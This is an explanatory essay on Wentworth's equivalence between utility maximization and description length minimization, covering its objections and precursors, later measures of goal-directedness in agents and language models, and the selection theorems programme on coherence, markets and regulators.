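# John Wentworth's "Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization" and the selection theorems programme

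## The 2021 result: maximizing utility as shortening a description of the world

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, each possible outcome has a numerical score called its utility, and the best action is the one with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Information theory, which Claude Shannon (1948) founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, deals with how many binary digits, or bits, it takes to store or send a message. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) showed that maximizing expected utility is mathematically the same as minimizing the average number of bits it takes to describe the world, provided the code for the description is fixed in advance.

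Wentworth is an independent researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In a 2022 podcast interview (AXRP, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*), he described his aim as turning intuitions about agency into mathematics. Biologists, he said, talk about a bacterium as if it gathered information and made decisions, but they model it as an ordinary dynamical system, and there is no known way to derive goals and beliefs from such a model. The 2021 result is part of this effort to formalize agency, as is the programme of "selection theorems" (results about what kind of agent evolution or machine-learning training will produce) that he proposed seven months later.

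### Optimization as pushing the world into few states

Wentworth started from the informal idea that optimizing means pushing the world into a small set of states from any of a large number of starting points. Two earlier writers had made versions of this idea precise.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring an agent's optimization power in bits, based on the agent's ranking of all possible states. The fraction of states that rank at least as high as the one the agent brought about is the chance of doing at least that well by picking a state at random. The optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that chance, so a one-in-a-million chance corresponds to about 20 bits.

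Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) focuses less on how improbable the final state is and more on whether the system still reaches it after a disturbance. His example is a group of people building a house. If the builders, their food, the lumber and the blueprint are sealed in a closed chamber, the contents of the chamber tend to evolve toward a configuration that includes a house. If someone knocked down a wall and moved the materials at night, the builders would fix this the next day. Flint's definition applies to the whole chamber and does not require separating the thing that optimizes from the thing it works on. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets the definition, though it is robust to far fewer disturbances.

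Wentworth kept the house example but redefined "few states" in terms of description length. If a probabilistic model assigns high probability to a house on the site, an efficient code for that model uses short strings for states of the world with a house and long strings for states with piles of lumber. Turning the lumber into a house then shortens the description of the site. There are only so many short strings, so only a few states can have short descriptions, and the new definition therefore recovers the old picture.

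### Codes, entropy and the cost of the wrong code

A binary code gives each possible state a string of 0s and 1s. Iain Murray's lecture slides, *Symbol codes* (2010), include an example with four symbols, A, B, C and D, which occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their codewords are 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a long run of them without separators. The average length is 1.75 bits per symbol, compared with 2 for a code that uses two digits for every symbol.

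The codewords cannot all be short. As David MacKay (2003) explains in the textbook chapter *Symbol Codes*, if each codeword of length L contributes 2^(−L), the total for the whole code cannot exceed 1. Giving one state a short codeword therefore means giving others longer ones. The average length is smallest when a state of probability p gets a codeword of length log2(1/p), or −log2 p.

This rule also works in reverse. If a code uses up its budget, the values 2^(−length) are positive and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and the code is the best one for that distribution. Choosing a code is therefore equivalent to choosing a probability distribution, and Wentworth's result depends on this equivalence more than on anything else.

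Real codewords have whole-number lengths, so they only approximate the ideal. In MacKay's code for English text, the codeword for e is 4 bits long when the ideal is 3.5, and the codeword for q is 9 bits long when the ideal is 10.3. The average is 4.15 bits per character, against an ideal of 4.11. Encoding many characters together shrinks the rounding error per character toward zero, so it makes sense to speak of a description 0.807 bits long.

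The ideal average has a name, entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the state is. It is zero if one state is certain. If n states are equally likely, it is log n, the largest value possible with n states.

Now suppose the code fits the wrong distribution. Use Murray's four codewords on a source where A, B, C and D are all equally likely. The average length is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits, though 2 would have been enough. In general, if states really follow distribution p and the code is the best one for q, then

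expected code length = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

which textbooks call the cross-entropy of p and q. The excess over the entropy of p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

In the example it is 0.25 bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same distribution.

An engineer whose code produces this excess should replace it with a better one. Wentworth instead deliberately chooses a code that doesn't suit the world, holds it fixed, and lets the world change until it does.

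### The equivalence, in both directions

Wentworth's setup has a few ingredients. X is the state of the world. θ stands for whatever the optimization can adjust. M1(θ) is the model that gives the actual probabilities of world states, and it depends on θ. M2 is a second model, fixed from the start, whose code describes the world. With the house, θ might be what the builders do, M1(θ) the resulting odds of various arrangements of lumber, and M2 the model under which there is probably a house. The quantity of interest is

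E[ −log P(X|M2) | M1(θ) ]

the average number of bits it takes to describe a state that M1 generates, in the code that is optimal for M2. A step of optimization replaces θ with some θ′ that makes this number smaller, unless θ already achieves the minimum.

Wentworth explained in reply to a commenter that M1 is an outside observer's model, not the optimizer's beliefs. There need not be an identifiable optimizer, since θ could be a quantity that changes over time in some physical system. He also allowed M1(θ) to be either a base model conditioned on θ as evidence or the same model after an intervention that sets θ, so the definition is compatible with both evidential and causal decision theory.

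Getting from a code to a utility function takes one line. Set

u(X) = log P(X|M2)

The utility of a state is then minus its code length, and whatever minimizes the average of one maximizes the average of the other.

The other direction takes slightly more work, because an arbitrary utility function does not look like the logarithm of a probability distribution. Utilities have some slack, though. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of the agent's choices. So look for numbers α > 0 and β such that

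αu(X) + β = log P(X|M2), or equivalently P(X|M2) = e^β · e^(αu(X))

An exponential is never negative, so the only remaining requirement is that the probabilities sum to 1. Choosing β = −log Σ e^(αu(x)), with the sum over all states, takes care of it:

P(X|M2) = e^(αu(X)) / Σ e^(αu(x))

States with high utility get high probability and short codes. The construction works for any α > 0, so each utility function has a family of target models. It is straightforward only when there are finitely many states; utilities that grow without bound need extra mathematical work.

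Taking minus the logarithm of both sides and averaging over M1 shows how tight the equivalence is:

expected code length = log Σ e^(αu(x)) − α · (expected utility)

The first term on the right does not depend on θ, so for a given α, every gain in expected utility corresponds to a proportional saving in description length. This holds for all actions, not only the best one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) redoes the derivation with powers of 2 so that lengths are in bits. It calls this sense of equivalence as strong as it can be, since the only changes to the utility function are a flipped sign and an added constant.

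In a review posted under Wentworth's piece, Leon Lang compared the result to machine learning in reverse. Training a generative model means adjusting the model until it assigns high probability to data from the world. In Wentworth's construction, the model is fixed and the agent adjusts the world to fit it.

### Splitting the objective in two

The definitions of entropy and KL divergence give an immediate decomposition:

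expected code length = H(M1) + KL(M1 || M2)

Wentworth interprets minimizing the first term as making the state of the world more predictable, and minimizing the second as bringing its distribution close to M2. Neither term can be negative.

The original post has the two distributions reversed, as KL(M2 || M1), and is missing some minus signs. Lang pointed out both errors, and Wentworth later restored one of the signs after another reader flagged it. The missing signs are harmless, but the order matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. The reversed version can be infinite where the correct one is small, as in the example below.

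An example world has three possible states, with utilities 0, 1 and 2. In base 2, M2 is proportional to 2^u, so the states have weights 1, 2 and 4, which sum to 7.

| State | Utility | Probability under M2 | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 1/7 | 2.807 |
| Middle | 1 | 2/7 | 1.807 |
| Best | 2 | 4/7 | 0.807 |

Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit. Suppose the agent can choose between getting the best state for certain and entering a lottery with the same odds as M2.

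| | Best state for certain | Lottery that copies M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2 | 1.429 |
| Expected code length | 0.807 | 1.379 |
| Entropy, H(M1) | 0 | 1.379 |
| KL(M1 \|\| M2) | 0.807 | 0 |

The certain outcome wins on utility and on code length, by the same margin of 0.571, as it must. But the lottery matches M2 perfectly and the certain outcome does not. An agent whose aim was to make the world's distribution look like M2 would enter the lottery and give up more than half a unit of utility. (With the distributions in the reverse order, the divergence for the certain outcome would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to two states that are possible under M2, and the decomposition would fail outright.)

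This limits the most quotable version of the result, that a utility maximizer is "trying to make the world look like a particular model". An agent that can lower the entropy will often do so even if the match gets worse. An anonymous commenter under Wentworth's post argued that in general, if θ can produce any distribution, the maximizer puts all the probability on the single best state, so the entropy is zero and the two terms never reach a balance. Wentworth replied that he had not meant them as a trade-off, and that the KL term still determines which state the agent picks. The example supports his second point. All three certain outcomes have zero entropy, and their divergences from M2 are 2.807, 1.807 and 0.807 bits, so only the KL term distinguishes the best one.

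### Holding the entropy fixed

The slogan holds without qualification when the agent cannot change the entropy. H(M1) is then constant, so minimizing expected code length is equivalent to minimizing KL(M1 || M2). Wentworth gives thermodynamics as an example. He also argues that the problem can always be put in this form by including more in the description of the world.

Wentworth's example is an agent who can let either a coin flip or a die roll determine an outcome X0. The coin flip has 1 bit of entropy and the die roll about 2.585, so the choice affects how unpredictable X0 is. The same situation can be described so that both the flip and the roll always happen, both results are part of the world state X, and the agent only chooses which one X0 copies. The entropy of X is then about 3.585 bits whichever the agent chooses. The target model has a uniform distribution over the added variables,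 so they give the agent no reason to prefer either choice.

The same treatment works on the three-state example. Suppose a fair seven-sided die is always rolled and the world state includes the roll. Under the lottery, a 1 produces the worst state, a 2 or 3 the middle state, and a 4 to 7 the best. Under the certain option, every roll produces the best state. The roll determines the rest of the world state in both cases, so the total entropy is log2 7, or 2.807 bits. The extended target model, M2′, keeps M2's probabilities for the three states and independently assigns probability 1/7 to each face of the die, so describing the roll adds 2.807 bits to every description.

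| With the die included | Best state for certain | Lottery that copies M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected code length | 3.615 | 4.186 |
| Entropy | 2.807 | 2.807 |
| KL divergence from M2′ | 0.807 | 1.379 |

The options are now in the right order, with the higher-utility option closer to the target. The lottery's divergence rises from zero to 1.379 bits, all of it because the state depends on the die roll. The lottery still gives the three states exactly the target odds, but the die roll determines the state, whereas the two are independent under M2′.

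The new divergences also exactly equal the old expected code lengths. This always happens when a uniform noise source fixes the entropy, because the bits the noise adds to the description cancel the bits of entropy. The repair is therefore sound, but the KL version adds no information to the code-length version. It does provide a setting in which "make the world look like the model" is literally true, but the model must then cover the noise as well as the outcomes the agent cares about.

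Wentworth gave the repair as an example and a sketch. Edouard Harris wrote out a general version in the comments and asked whether it was right. Harris adds to the original variable X0 a second variable X0′, under these conditions:

- In the new M1, X0 and X0′ are independent for every θ, and X0 keeps the distribution it had before.
- In the new M2 they are independent too, X0 again keeps its old distribution, and X0′ is uniform.

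Expected code length then rises by the same constant for every θ, the logarithm of the number of values X0′ can take, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. For total entropy to stay constant too, the entropy of X0′ must rise by exactly as much as the entropy of X0 falls. The listed conditions don't guarantee this, so one has to choose the noise to make the two changes cancel. Wentworth answered that "the construction is correct" and added that M2 doesn't really need to change, since one can apply the original M2 to the original variables and leave out the new ones.

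Harris's extra variable differs slightly from the die above in being independent of the outcome, so it amounts to the randomness that the agent has kept out of the outcome. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had already given a physical example, in which a switch determines whether the world survives and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing the switch to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty from it. By the second law of thermodynamics, that uncertainty must move elsewhere, for instance into a photon of waste heat, leaving the switch and photon together as disordered as before. Yudkowsky remarks that people care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, and that if preferences did not divide the world in some such way, the second law would rule out optimization.

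### What Wentworth thought it might be good for

Wentworth made modest claims for the result. He thought it gave utility functions more meaning by treating them as descriptions of a world to aim at, rather than only as orderings of preferences. He also considered information theory a firmer basis for probability than the usual one, coherence theorems, which show that any strategy not beaten by another in every case can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Information theory did not cover goals or agents, but the equivalence expresses expected utility in its terms. He called this a "potentially-promising step toward better foundations of agency".

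He presented the rest of his list as conjecture. He imagined that there are undiscovered coherence theorems that use only information theory. Ordinary coherence theorems need a resource that an agent can waste, usually money, as a measuring stick, and he suggested that negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder, might fill that role. He also mentioned a possible link to heat engines, and wrote that the formulation "smells like" it could suit embedded agency, the study of agents made of the same stuff as the world they act on.

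His last guess was that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had "already said all this". He was right about the central formula, and a commenter, mattmacdermott, explained the correspondence under the post. In Friston's theory of active inference, an agent picks the policy with the lowest "expected free energy", which has two parts. One part favors policies that gain information. The other is the expected code length of outcomes under a distribution that encodes the agent's preferences. Friston often builds that distribution as Wentworth does, by exponentiating a utility function and normalizing. When he does, minimizing expected free energy without the information-gain part amounts to maximizing expected utility. One difference is that Friston averages over the agent's own beliefs, whereas Wentworth averages over M1, an observer's model of what will actually happen.

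## Does the result measure goal-directedness?

Wentworth's formula can't by itself measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. If pursuing a goal means shortening the world's description in some code, the measure would seem to be the number of bits saved, and the formula leaves too much about that number unspecified, starting with how much utility one bit represents.

### The scale factor

The three-state example set α to 1. With α = 2, the states' weights become 1, 4 and 16, which sum to 21.

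| State | Probability under M2, α = 1 | Code length (bits) | Probability under M2, α = 2 | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1/7 | 2.807 | 1/21 | 4.392 |
| Middle | 2/7 | 1.807 | 4/21 | 2.392 |
| Best | 4/7 | 0.807 | 16/21 | 0.392 |

Moving from the middle state to the best one used to save 1 bit and now saves 2, though the agent makes the same choices. With α = 10, the move would save 10 bits. Wentworth pointed out this freedom to choose α in the original post.

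Some comparisons don't depend on α. If two builders start from the same pile of lumber and one saves twice as many bits as the other in a given code, the ratio stays at two for every α. But a builder and a chess player have different utility functions, and the formula provides no way to match the scales of those functions.

### Utilities with no ceiling

Daniel Kokotajlo asked, in a comment on Wentworth's post, how the equivalence could hold for utilities with no upper or lower limit, such as pleasure minus pain or the number of paperclips. A code length cannot fall below zero, so a system that minimizes it has a best possible state, but someone who wants paperclips can always want more.

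Rohin Shah answered that higher utilities require bigger worlds. If at most 10 paperclips can exist, the unoptimized world might take 100 bits to describe and the best one 1 bit. If 10^100 can exist, the world must be enormous, and the unoptimized version might take 10^101 bits, but the best one still takes 1 bit. The extra room for improvement comes from longer descriptions of bad states.

Wentworth worked through the infinite case. The construction fails when Σ e^(αu) is infinite, because then no choice of β makes the probabilities sum to 1. This can happen even when utilities are bounded above. For example, the sum is infinite if every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1. Very low utilities cause no problem, since their exponentials approach zero.

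Wentworth's solution is to cap the number of paperclips and let the cap rise. Suppose each paperclip is worth one bit and the cap is 99. A world with 10 paperclips then takes about 90 bits to describe, and a world with 11 takes about 89. With a cap of 999, the lengths are about 990 and 989 bits. As the cap rises, both lengths grow without limit, but their difference stays at 1 bit. Wentworth therefore discards the growing part and records the differences in an unnormalized distribution, one whose total is infinite.

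This repair seems sound, though it doesn't help with lotteries whose expected utility is infinite. With the repair, only differences in length are meaningful, and their size still depends on α.

### Any behavior shortens some description

A more serious objection is that every system maximizes some utility function. The essay *Consequentialists*, an account of Yudkowsky's views on agency, gives the example of a rock, which perfectly maximizes a utility function that scores whatever it did at each moment above everything else it might have done. By Wentworth's construction, the rock also minimizes description length under a code that gives its actual history the shortest string.

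The result therefore translates a statement about a utility function into a statement about a code, and someone has to supply the utility function first. It is not a test for agency, because it never rules any system out.

An optimizer need not prefer simple worlds, though the phrase "short description" can suggest that it does. An agent that arranges 1,000 coins might want one particular jumbled sequence of heads and tails. Its M2 might give that sequence probability 1/2 and divide the rest evenly among all the others. The jumbled sequence then has a 1-bit description, while a row of 1,000 heads takes about 1,001 bits, even though it is easy to describe in English. The code is fixed in advance and reflects what the agent wants, which can be arbitrarily complicated.

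One way to exclude the rock is to count only simple utility functions. *Consequentialists* proposes calling something an agent to the extent that a simplicity-weighted utility function predicts its behavior. No simple function predicts the rock better than ordinary physics. If you put a hundred-dollar bill on top of it, it doesn't use the money or stop you from taking it back. The essay concedes that "simple" depends on a choice of language, but treats this as tolerable because other useful theories of inference also need a sensible starting point.

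A commenter replied that simplicity isn't enough. Minimizing some reasonably concise function would probably reproduce the computation of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. But that would be a function of weights and activations, and would reveal little about what the characters the model plays want, or how agentic they are. The commenter expected the same of approximate functions more compact than the network itself. The essay's author largely agreed, and suspected that something similar might be true of human brains. If so, a compact utility-like function can describe a system's computation accurately while revealing little about goals.

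The other approach is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) considers a system that moves deterministically between states and values only its final state. Suppose it can reach every state from every other at each step, and its policy is always to stay put. It then stays in state A when it could move to B, and in B when it could move to A, so the policy can be optimal only if A and B are equally good. The same holds for every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care where it ends up. In coding terms, the policy minimizes the description length of the final state from every starting point only if the code makes all descriptions equally long.

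This behavior fails only because the result doesn't allow rewards along the way. If each step could be rewarded, one could reward staying put. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. The right arrangement of charges can produce any field, but only some fields are possible in a vacuum, away from the charges.

A commenter on the post asked whether assuming utilities over outcomes already assumes most of what coherence theorems are meant to establish. Wentworth answered that the 2021 piece supplies the missing part. There he argues that optimizing part of the world, in Flint's or Yudkowsky's sense, already amounts to maximizing a utility function over that part, with or without a separate optimizer. The toy theorem then adds the optimizer, which makes it a substantive question whether a particular policy maximizes a utility function over anything far away.

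The commenter accepted this but added that, for any system, one can choose a code in which its effects on some distant region have the shortest description. On this view, "everything is an optimizer relative to some encoding scheme", and how dangerous an AI is depends on how close its scheme is to ours.

The commenter is right about a single run of a system, since a code chosen afterwards can fit any outcome. The stay-put policy shows that this fails when one code has to fit the outcomes from many starting points. A second commenter offered a different defense, that all universal codes agree up to a fixed prefix and that physical limits bound the prefix's length. This may help justify a preference for simple utility functions, but it doesn't constrain Wentworth's M2, which can be any distribution.

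### What earlier work already had

The central formula is at least eleven years older than Wentworth's post. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, asked what a reward function must look like if rewards are real numbers, add up across joint events, and are higher for more probable events. The only possibility is

reward = k log(probability), for some k > 0

They also proved the converse by converting any scores with an upper limit into log-probabilities. Wentworth later used the same construction, including its free scale factor. They state the result for any countable set of outcomes, but Wentworth's constant-utility example shows that, for an infinite set, the sum that normalises the probabilities must also be finite. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) calls α a "conversion factor" between utility and information.

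Ortega and Braun's work already included the expected code length. In their framework, when an agent interacts with an environment, its expected reward is minus the cross-entropy between the actual distribution of interactions and the agent's own distribution. The agent's distribution both generates its actions and encodes its expectations about the environment, whereas Wentworth's M2 is separate from any agent and is used only to score the world.

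Friston's active inference also had the formula. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020), which Friston co-wrote, came closer to the slogan about making the world look like a model. Its agent minimizes the KL divergence from the actual distribution of its inputs and internal variables to a target distribution. With rewards, the target is e^(reward) divided by a normalizing constant, though it may be left unnormalized. According to the thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), one objective can cover both perception and action because an agent can still change its future observations, which is where its "desire distribution" becomes relevant.

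Minimizing KL divergence differs from maximizing expected utility, as the lottery that copies M2 showed. The scale factor α now affects behavior by setting how much randomness the agent tolerates. An agent that minimizes KL divergence and can produce any distribution will copy M2 exactly, so in the three-state example it reaches the best state 57% of the time when α is 1 and 76% of the time when α is 2. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, also recasts active inference as divergence minimization, and finds that for action the resulting criterion differs from expected free energy by an entropy term.

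Hafner and colleagues also saw the triviality problem. They note that their framework can describe any system that has reached a steady state, by taking the system's actual distribution as the target. They count this as a sign of generality, which is reasonable for a framework meant to organize objectives. A test for agency with the same property would fail, because it would count every such system as an agent.

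Very little of the mathematics was new in 2021. Wentworth's contribution was to state it without an agent, perception or sensory inputs, and to connect it to the idea that optimization pushes the world into a small set of states.

### Measures that do give a number

Yudkowsky's count of optimization bits avoids the scale problem by using only the ranking of states. If the three states in the example count equally, reaching the best one takes log2 3, or 1.585 bits, and reaching the middle one takes 0.585. Doubling the utilities changes neither number. But the measure ignores how much better one state is than another, and it needs a fixed way of counting states, which Wentworth's formula does not. Dividing the worst state into eight variants raises the figure for the best state to log2 10, or 3.32 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* keeps the sizes of the utilities and equates one unit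 of utility with one bit, so the arbitrary choice of scale becomes a choice of units for the utility function.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead let the system's behavior determine the scale. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has goals to the extent that assuming so helps to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares two predictions of a system's actions. One supposes that it picks actions at random. The other supposes that it pursues a utility function U with some degree of competence β, so that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β · expected utility). For a single decision,

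MEG = max over β of E[ log P(action | U, β) − log(1/number of actions) ]

where the average is over what the system actually does. This is a saving in description length as well, but the thing described is the system's actions, and the comparison is with a code that treats all actions alike.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in natural-log units, and one that always does scores 0.69, or 1 bit. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the predicted log-probability of the second mouse's choice from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behaviour had not changed. Fitting β removes this effect, because the best β halves when the utilities double.

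MEG is zero for random behavior and for goals the system cannot affect. It is as high for a mouse that always flees the cheese as for one that always finds it, though MacDermott and colleagues say that giving the score a positive or negative sign could distinguish the two. They also tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal region, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal.

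The user of MEG has to specify which variables the goal may concern, and exclude the system's own actions, to avoid the rock's trivial utility function. If the goal can concern those actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MEG is uninformative about a language model when the candidate goals concern only the text it outputs.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their cases are weak objections. They observe that all behavior in a maze with no cheese scores zero, but that is the right score if the behavior carries no evidence either way. Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Each goal gives a different utility function and possibly a different score, and the mathematics doesn't determine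 which goal to use. Rajcic and Søgaard also note that the calculation can become intractable when two mice respond to each other.

### Scores for language models

A system can do badly at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able, and MEG doesn't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as the share of its own ability that a model uses:

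GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

Changing the units of performance doesn't affect the score. The task sets the goal, random choice scores 0, and performance at the model's full ability scores 1, whereas Wentworth's formula fixes none of these. Full ability was estimated by testing models on parts of a task separately and simulating how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task.

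The tasks involved stacking up to five blocks, in some cases after measuring their heights with a noisy instrument. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. On a task that combined planning and building, neither was perfect, but both used nearly all their ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost flawlessly when building was the whole task, but did no better than the others on the combined task, so they scored lower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

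The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The ranking of models was similar across tasks, which is some evidence that the measure reflects a stable trait. However, the measure only covers the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may get a low score while pursuing another goal quite well.

Newer work looks inside the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids drawn in text. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

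They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This test holds fixed the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. Wentworth's formula, which averages over an observer's M1, has no term for those beliefs. The evidence is only suggestive, because the model's moves fit the reconstructed map less well overall (82.5%) than the real grid (about 87%), and altering the activity at single layers didn't reliably change its moves.

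*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same model, also infers the goal. It estimates from the model's choices how much the model values each state, then calculates how much value each move loses compared with the best move given the model's decoded beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though its decoded beliefs about its location had become less precise. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

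The inferred values are a weak point. On states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among the four moves would get 25%. The gap also depends on the scale factor β, which Okcu and colleagues set to 1. Without a penalty on large values, the choices determine only the product of β and the values, so setting β to 2 would halve both the values and the gap. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the figures in the drop from 0.467 to 0.268 are on different scales.

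## The selection theorems programme and the agent-like structure problem

The measures above all start with a system and a candidate goal. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposed starting with the process that produced the system. Natural selection, machine-learning training and competition for profit all keep some designs and discard others, and he wanted theorems about which designs they keep.

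A selection theorem, as he defined it, is a result about which type signatures of agent a selection process will favor in some broad class of environments. "Type signature" is a programmer's term for the kinds of data a function accepts and returns. For an agent it covers three things:

- Representation: what the agent's main parts are, and what data structure could stand for each of them.
- Interfaces: what passes between the parts, and between the agent and its environment.
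- Embedding: how this abstract description relates to the neurons, proteins or network weights that make up the actual system.

Most theorems assume some of this and derive the rest. They also don't have to mention selection. It is enough to prove that all the best designs share some property, if there is reason to think selection finds those designs.

Wentworth started from the fact that researchers disagree even about what a utility function is a function of. In coherence theorems, it scores the outcomes of bets. AI researchers often apply it to states of the world or to whole histories. People, he thought, mostly care about things in their mental models of the world, such as a friend's happiness, which nobody can observe directly.

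Wentworth expected good theorems to help with AI alignment in two ways. First, inferring human values from behavior requires assumptions about what values are, and the usual one, a utility function, fits people badly. Natural selection produced human psychology, so a theorem about what natural selection produces could supply better assumptions. Second, a theorem might show which training conditions give AI systems unintended goals and what to look for inside the network. By his 2022 AXRP interview, Wentworth had decided that "selection theorems" was a bad name, but he still described the same strategy.

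### Bets, wealth and markets

Wentworth's best-known examples of selection theorems are the coherence theorems, which show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. They assume that there is a resource like money, that the agent interacts with its environment only through bets on specified outcomes, and that its preferences don't depend on its internal state. Connecting them to selection requires the further premise that evolution or competition will replace a dominated strategy with a better one if it can find one.

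Rohin Shah, who had earlier argued that coherence does not imply goal-directed behavior, stressed how much depends on the extra assumptions. One such assumption is that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Wentworth also saw the hidden assumptions as the theorems' main weakness. In a discussion under *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he said he wanted to know in what sense a bacterium, unlike a rock, approximates an expected utility maximizer. Shah preferred to study particular routes to advanced AI, but thought the programme could plausibly lead to a better understanding of agency.

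The Kelly criterion is more directly about selection. It assumes a series of independent bets in which a bettor can stake anything up to their whole wealth. Whoever maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth at each step then has the highest long-run growth rate, with probability 1. For example, if each bet pays even money and has a 60% chance of winning, staking everything maximizes expected wealth, but 99.4% of bettors who do this are bankrupt after ten rounds. The Kelly bettor stakes 20% of their wealth each time and grows it by about 2% per round in the long run. The bettors left in the market are those who act as if they care about the logarithm of wealth, though this doesn't imply that anyone ought to care about it.

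A puzzle about markets drew Wentworth to the subject. Traders can't reliably extract money from an ideal financial market, so the coherence theorems suggest that it should have a utility function, but in general it doesn't. On AXRP, he gave the example of a market whose traders go from holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to 150 of each. They might end up willing to swap the shares one for one or two for one, depending on how they got there, because some sequences of trades enrich people who like Apple and others enrich people who like Google. The distribution of wealth is an internal state of the market, which the coherence theorems rule out.

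Wentworth concluded that the right type signature for such systems is a committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto. He showed that, for choices without uncertainty, such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles. He only conjectured the version with probabilities.

He later withdrew the broader claim. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell set out an argument by Nate Soares that such a committee has reason to turn itself into a single utility maximizer. In their example, John and David share a pizza and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John likes anchovy less than either, and David likes it more than either. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But they could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as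 often as before. Some mushroom pizzas would then become pepperoni, which both prefer. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares accepts that a system can be impossible to drain of money and still lack a utility function. The system must also not pass up free money, and a committee without the contract does pass it up.

Elliott Thornley, who wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can shut down, objected that this applies only to a committee that considers one trade at a time. A committee that looks ahead can refuse any sequence of trades when another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It would accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni and still have no general preference between anchovy and mushroom. Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which trades are coming, and Thornley replied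 that they can plan with probabilities.

Thornley seems right to me about agents that plan. But the case that matters most for selection is a training process that shapes a short-sighted agent in advance, and Soares's argument still has some force there, depending on how likely each trap is. In one of Thornley's examples, two traps are equally likely, and the agent has a 50% chance of falling into one whether or not the designer completes its preferences.

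### How a bottleneck forces a model

Wentworth's remaining example, the Gooder Regulator theorem, comes closer to describing what an agent contains than the results so far, which concern what it does. It repairs a theorem from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that acts to control an outcome, such as a thermostat. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth wrote that the 1970 paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper.

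Conant and Ashby's regulator sees the state S of a system and chooses an output R. Together these determine an outcome Z, and the aim is to make Z as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy. If the regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always choosing whichever is more common overall. So under the best regulator each state leads to a single outcome. Any randomness left in R doesn't affect Z, and removing it makes R a function of S. In the proof, "being a model" means only that R is a function of S, so a regulator that copies its input straight to its output qualifies.

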